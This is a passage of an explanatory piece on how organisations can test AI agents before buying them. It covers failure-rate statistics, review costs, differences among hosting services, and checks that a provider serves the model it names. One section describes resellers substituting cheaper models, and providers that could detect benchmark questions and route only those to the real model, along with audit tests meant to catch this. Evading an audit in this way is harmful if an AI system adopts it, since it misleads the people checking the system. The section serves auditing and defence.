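Most buyers will have to measure what the vendor left out. Suppose a hotel group wants an agent to issue refunds unattended, will accept at most one mistake in 100, and can't find a failure rate anywhere in the vendor's material. If the agent's true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is

(1 − p)^n.

The failure rate at which this chance drops to 5 percent is the upper 95 percent bound, the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test. Solving for p gives

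p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Thirty clean runs are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5 percent, and 100 clean runs with a rate of up to 3 percent. The hotel group needs about 300 clean runs to show that the rate is below 1 percent. If the agent fails once, the group needs 473 runs in total, and if it fails twice, 628.

A buyer who rejects every agent after a single failure will also turn away many good ones. An agent whose true failure rate is one in 200 refunds comfortably meets the hotel group's standard, but it has only a 22 percent chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. Even an agent that fails once in 1,000 refunds would pass only 74 percent of the time. It therefore makes sense to plan for a longer test from the start.

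The 300 runs also need to be on different tasks, because an agent may get one request right every time and a slightly different one wrong every time. Writing 30 refund requests and running each one ten times would be much easier, but if the agent behaves this way, the nine extra runs of each request add no information. The group would have 30 independent results instead of 300, and could rule out only failure rates above 9.5 percent. Repeats add as much information as new tasks only if the agent's failures are scattered at random across all requests, and the group can't know that in advance.

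Repeating tasks is still the only way to measure pass^k. A sensible compromise would be to run most tasks once and a random subset, perhaps 50 of them, five times each.

The tasks should come from the organisation's own recent work, picked at random, because people who write test cases from memory tend to produce tidy ones. But a random sample includes few rare cases. If 2 percent of refunds exceed $1,000, a sample of 300 will contain about six of them, far too few to show that the agent handles large refunds safely. The group could test those separately or keep a person in charge of them.

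During the test, the buyer should also record what each run costs, how long it takes, and whether a fallback model answered. These records take almost no effort to keep and provide several of the other figures that vendors tend to leave out.

### The cost of an accepted result

Once a buyer knows the success rate, it can compare agents on what a usable result costs. Suppose a person reviews every result and the agent tries again after each failure. If attempts succeed independently with probability s, the agent needs 1/s attempts on average. The expected cost is then

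cost per accepted result = (attempt cost + review cost) / s.

This is the cost per correct answer from earlier, plus the cost of the reviewer's time. The table compares an agent that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 60 percent of the time with one that costs $2 and succeeds 90 percent of the time.

| | $1 agent, 60% success | $2 agent, 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| Free, perfect automatic check | $1.67 | $2.22 |
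| $10 review that catches every failure | $18.33 | $13.33 |
| $10 review that misses one failure in five | $16.18 | $13.04 |
| Accepted results that are wrong, with that weaker review | 11.8% | 2.2% |
| Cost with the weaker review, if each wrong result does $100 of damage | $27.94 | $15.22 |

The agent with the lower price per attempt is cheaper overall only if a review costs less than $1. Above that, the more reliable agent is cheaper, so a buyer who compared only the prices per attempt would usually choose the wrong agent for work that people have to check.

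Weaker review seems to save money, because the reviewer accepts some bad results and the agent makes fewer attempts. The cost of the first agent falls from $18.33 to $16.18, but nearly one accepted result in eight is now wrong. With m as the share of failures that review misses and h as the damage from each one, the full formula is

cost = [attempt cost + review cost + m(1 − s)h] / [s + m(1 − s)].

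Buyers can estimate m by mixing some known failures into the work that reviewers check. They shouldn't assume m is small, because many of the Thinkingbox failures would have passed a simple inspection.

The formula also assumes that trying again helps. If the first agent always fails on the same 40 percent of tasks, the company would do better to try each task once and have an employee do the ones that fail. If the employee's work costs $30 per task, the average cost of a task is $23 with the first agent and $15 with the second.

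### Testing the service that the buyer will use

A careful test can still mislead if it runs on a different service from the one the organisation buys. This happens easily with open-weight models, which many companies host under the same name.

Stenstrom and colleagues ran the same open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, through three hosting companies on 128 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, charts and databases. The scores were 26.12, 62.25 and 68.27 out of 100. Two of the hosts had limits that a buyer could not have learned from the model's name. The first, DeepInfra, accepted at most four images per request, while some of the tasks needed 13. The second, CoreWeave, advertised a maximum output of 262,144 tokens but cut the model off at 32,768.

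Each service was tested only once, so the 6-point gap between the second and third could be partly chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the 42-point gap, but that gap matters only to buyers whose work is similar to the test. A company that never sends more than four images would not be affected by DeepInfra's limit.

They propose checking that a service can handle the job before scoring it. Their ten checks cover requirements such as the number of images, output length and tool use. One system, which combined two models from the Chinese company Z.AI, passed all ten and then failed repeatedly because it wrapped its answers in prose when the task required structured data alone. Software that could extract the data from the prose would have accepted most of those answers. The organisation should therefore run the test's results through the same software it will use afterwards.

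How a tester counts failed responses can also change a model's ranking. Stenstrom and colleagues ranked GPT-5.6 Luna fifth of eleven, with a score of 78.65, when they included failed responses, and first when they left them out. A buyer who reads that a model is "accurate on completed tasks" should ask how many tasks it didn't complete.

All three authors work for Iterate.ai, which sells AI systems to businesses. They wrote the tasks and keep them secret, so outsiders can't check the scores, and they didn't ask the vendors they ranked for a response. None of Iterate.ai's own products appears in the ranking. Others can easily verify the limits on images and output length, though, and the case for testing the exact service doesn't depend on the ranking.

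In a larger study, *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) used data from late 2025 and found wide differences among 29 companies hosting open-weight models, mostly Chinese ones. List prices for a given model tended to be similar across hosts, while speed, maximum input length and error handling varied more. Choosing among hosts could cut costs for one model by 37.8 percent compared with using the developer's official service, and could raise speed for another by about 90 percent.

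This is roughly what one would expect if hosts compete on the visible price and neglect less visible attributes. But hosts that hide nothing would also differ in speed if they had different hardware and different numbers of customers. Li and colleagues didn't test whether the answers were equally good. They work for QingCheng.AI, whose AI Ping service routes requests between hosts, so the company benefits if customers believe the choice of host matters.

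With closed models, the buyer has fewer hosts to choose from but still has to match the pilot's settings to those of the live service. A pilot at "max" effort is a poor guide to a service that will run at "medium", and one on a version with looser safeguards can miss refusals that customers will get later. The simplest way to avoid both problems is to run the pilot through the account, software and default settings that the organisation will use after it signs.

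### Is it really the model on the label?

A provider could also serve a different model from the one it names. For example, it might save money by quantizing the model, which means storing its numbers less precisely.

An organisation can check whether a provider is serving the model it advertises by sending the same prompts to the provider and to a trusted copy of the model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a statistical test of whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same source. In the summer of 2024, 11 of 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models gave answers that differed statistically from those of the released versions. A difference doesn't prove that the answers were worse or that anyone meant to deceive, and these figures are more than two years old.

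The evidence against unofficial resellers is stronger. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied services that resell access to models from companies such as OpenAI and Google, often in countries where those companies don't sell. The researchers identified 17 resellers, whose services appear in 187 research papers, and tested three. Of 24 models on offer, 11 failed a test that identifies a model from its style of answering. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82 percent through Google's official service, while the model that each of the three resellers sold under that name scored about 37 percent.

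Such fingerprint tests can show only what is probable, and the researchers don't claim to know what the resellers intended. Their results don't apply to the 14 resellers they didn't test, and even less to the vendors' own services. But the results are a good reason to avoid a discount seller that won't say where its models come from. Individuals who didn't disclose their identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four have since closed.

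A provider determined to cheat would be hard to catch. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that a provider could recognise benchmark questions and send only those to the real model, or mix real and substitute answers at random. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) partly addresses this with a test that uses ordinary-looking questions and asks each only once, so the provider can't easily tell it is being audited.

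Customers of closed models have no trusted copy of the model to compare with. They can save the answers from their pilot and send the same prompts again every month. This could reveal a later change, but not whether the pilot used the advertised model.

### Who can afford to test?

The charges for running a test can be low. Stenstrom and colleagues report measured model costs of $245.99 for their study of eleven systems. People's time costs far more. If an employee earning $50 an hour needs an hour to prepare each task and its correct answer, 300 tasks cost $15,000. Reviewing the 300 results once, at $10 each, adds $3,000. A bank can justify spending $18,000 before it lets an agent handle payments, but a small firm that spends $50 a month on tokens can't.

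The results also go out of date when the vendor changes the product. The tasks stay useful for longer, so an organisation gets more for its money if it can rerun them quickly. A customer with the five-day right to leave in OpenAI's agreement would need the tasks and reviewers ready before the notice arrived.

Shared testing would help smaller buyers most. Kuehnert and colleagues suggest that governments tell each other about their experiences with vendors. The GovAI Coalition, with more than 600 member organisations, could go further by pooling tests. If 60 cities wanted an agent to answer questions about building permits, each could contribute five tasks to a shared test of 300, which vendors would take instead of filling out dozens of forms.

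The cities would have to agree on a configuration and keep the tasks away from vendors. Some cities would have local rules that the shared tasks don't cover. Each city could use the joint results to choose a product and then run 30 of its own cases through it. Thirty cases would give little information about rare failures, but they would be enough to catch an agent that badly misapplied the local rules.
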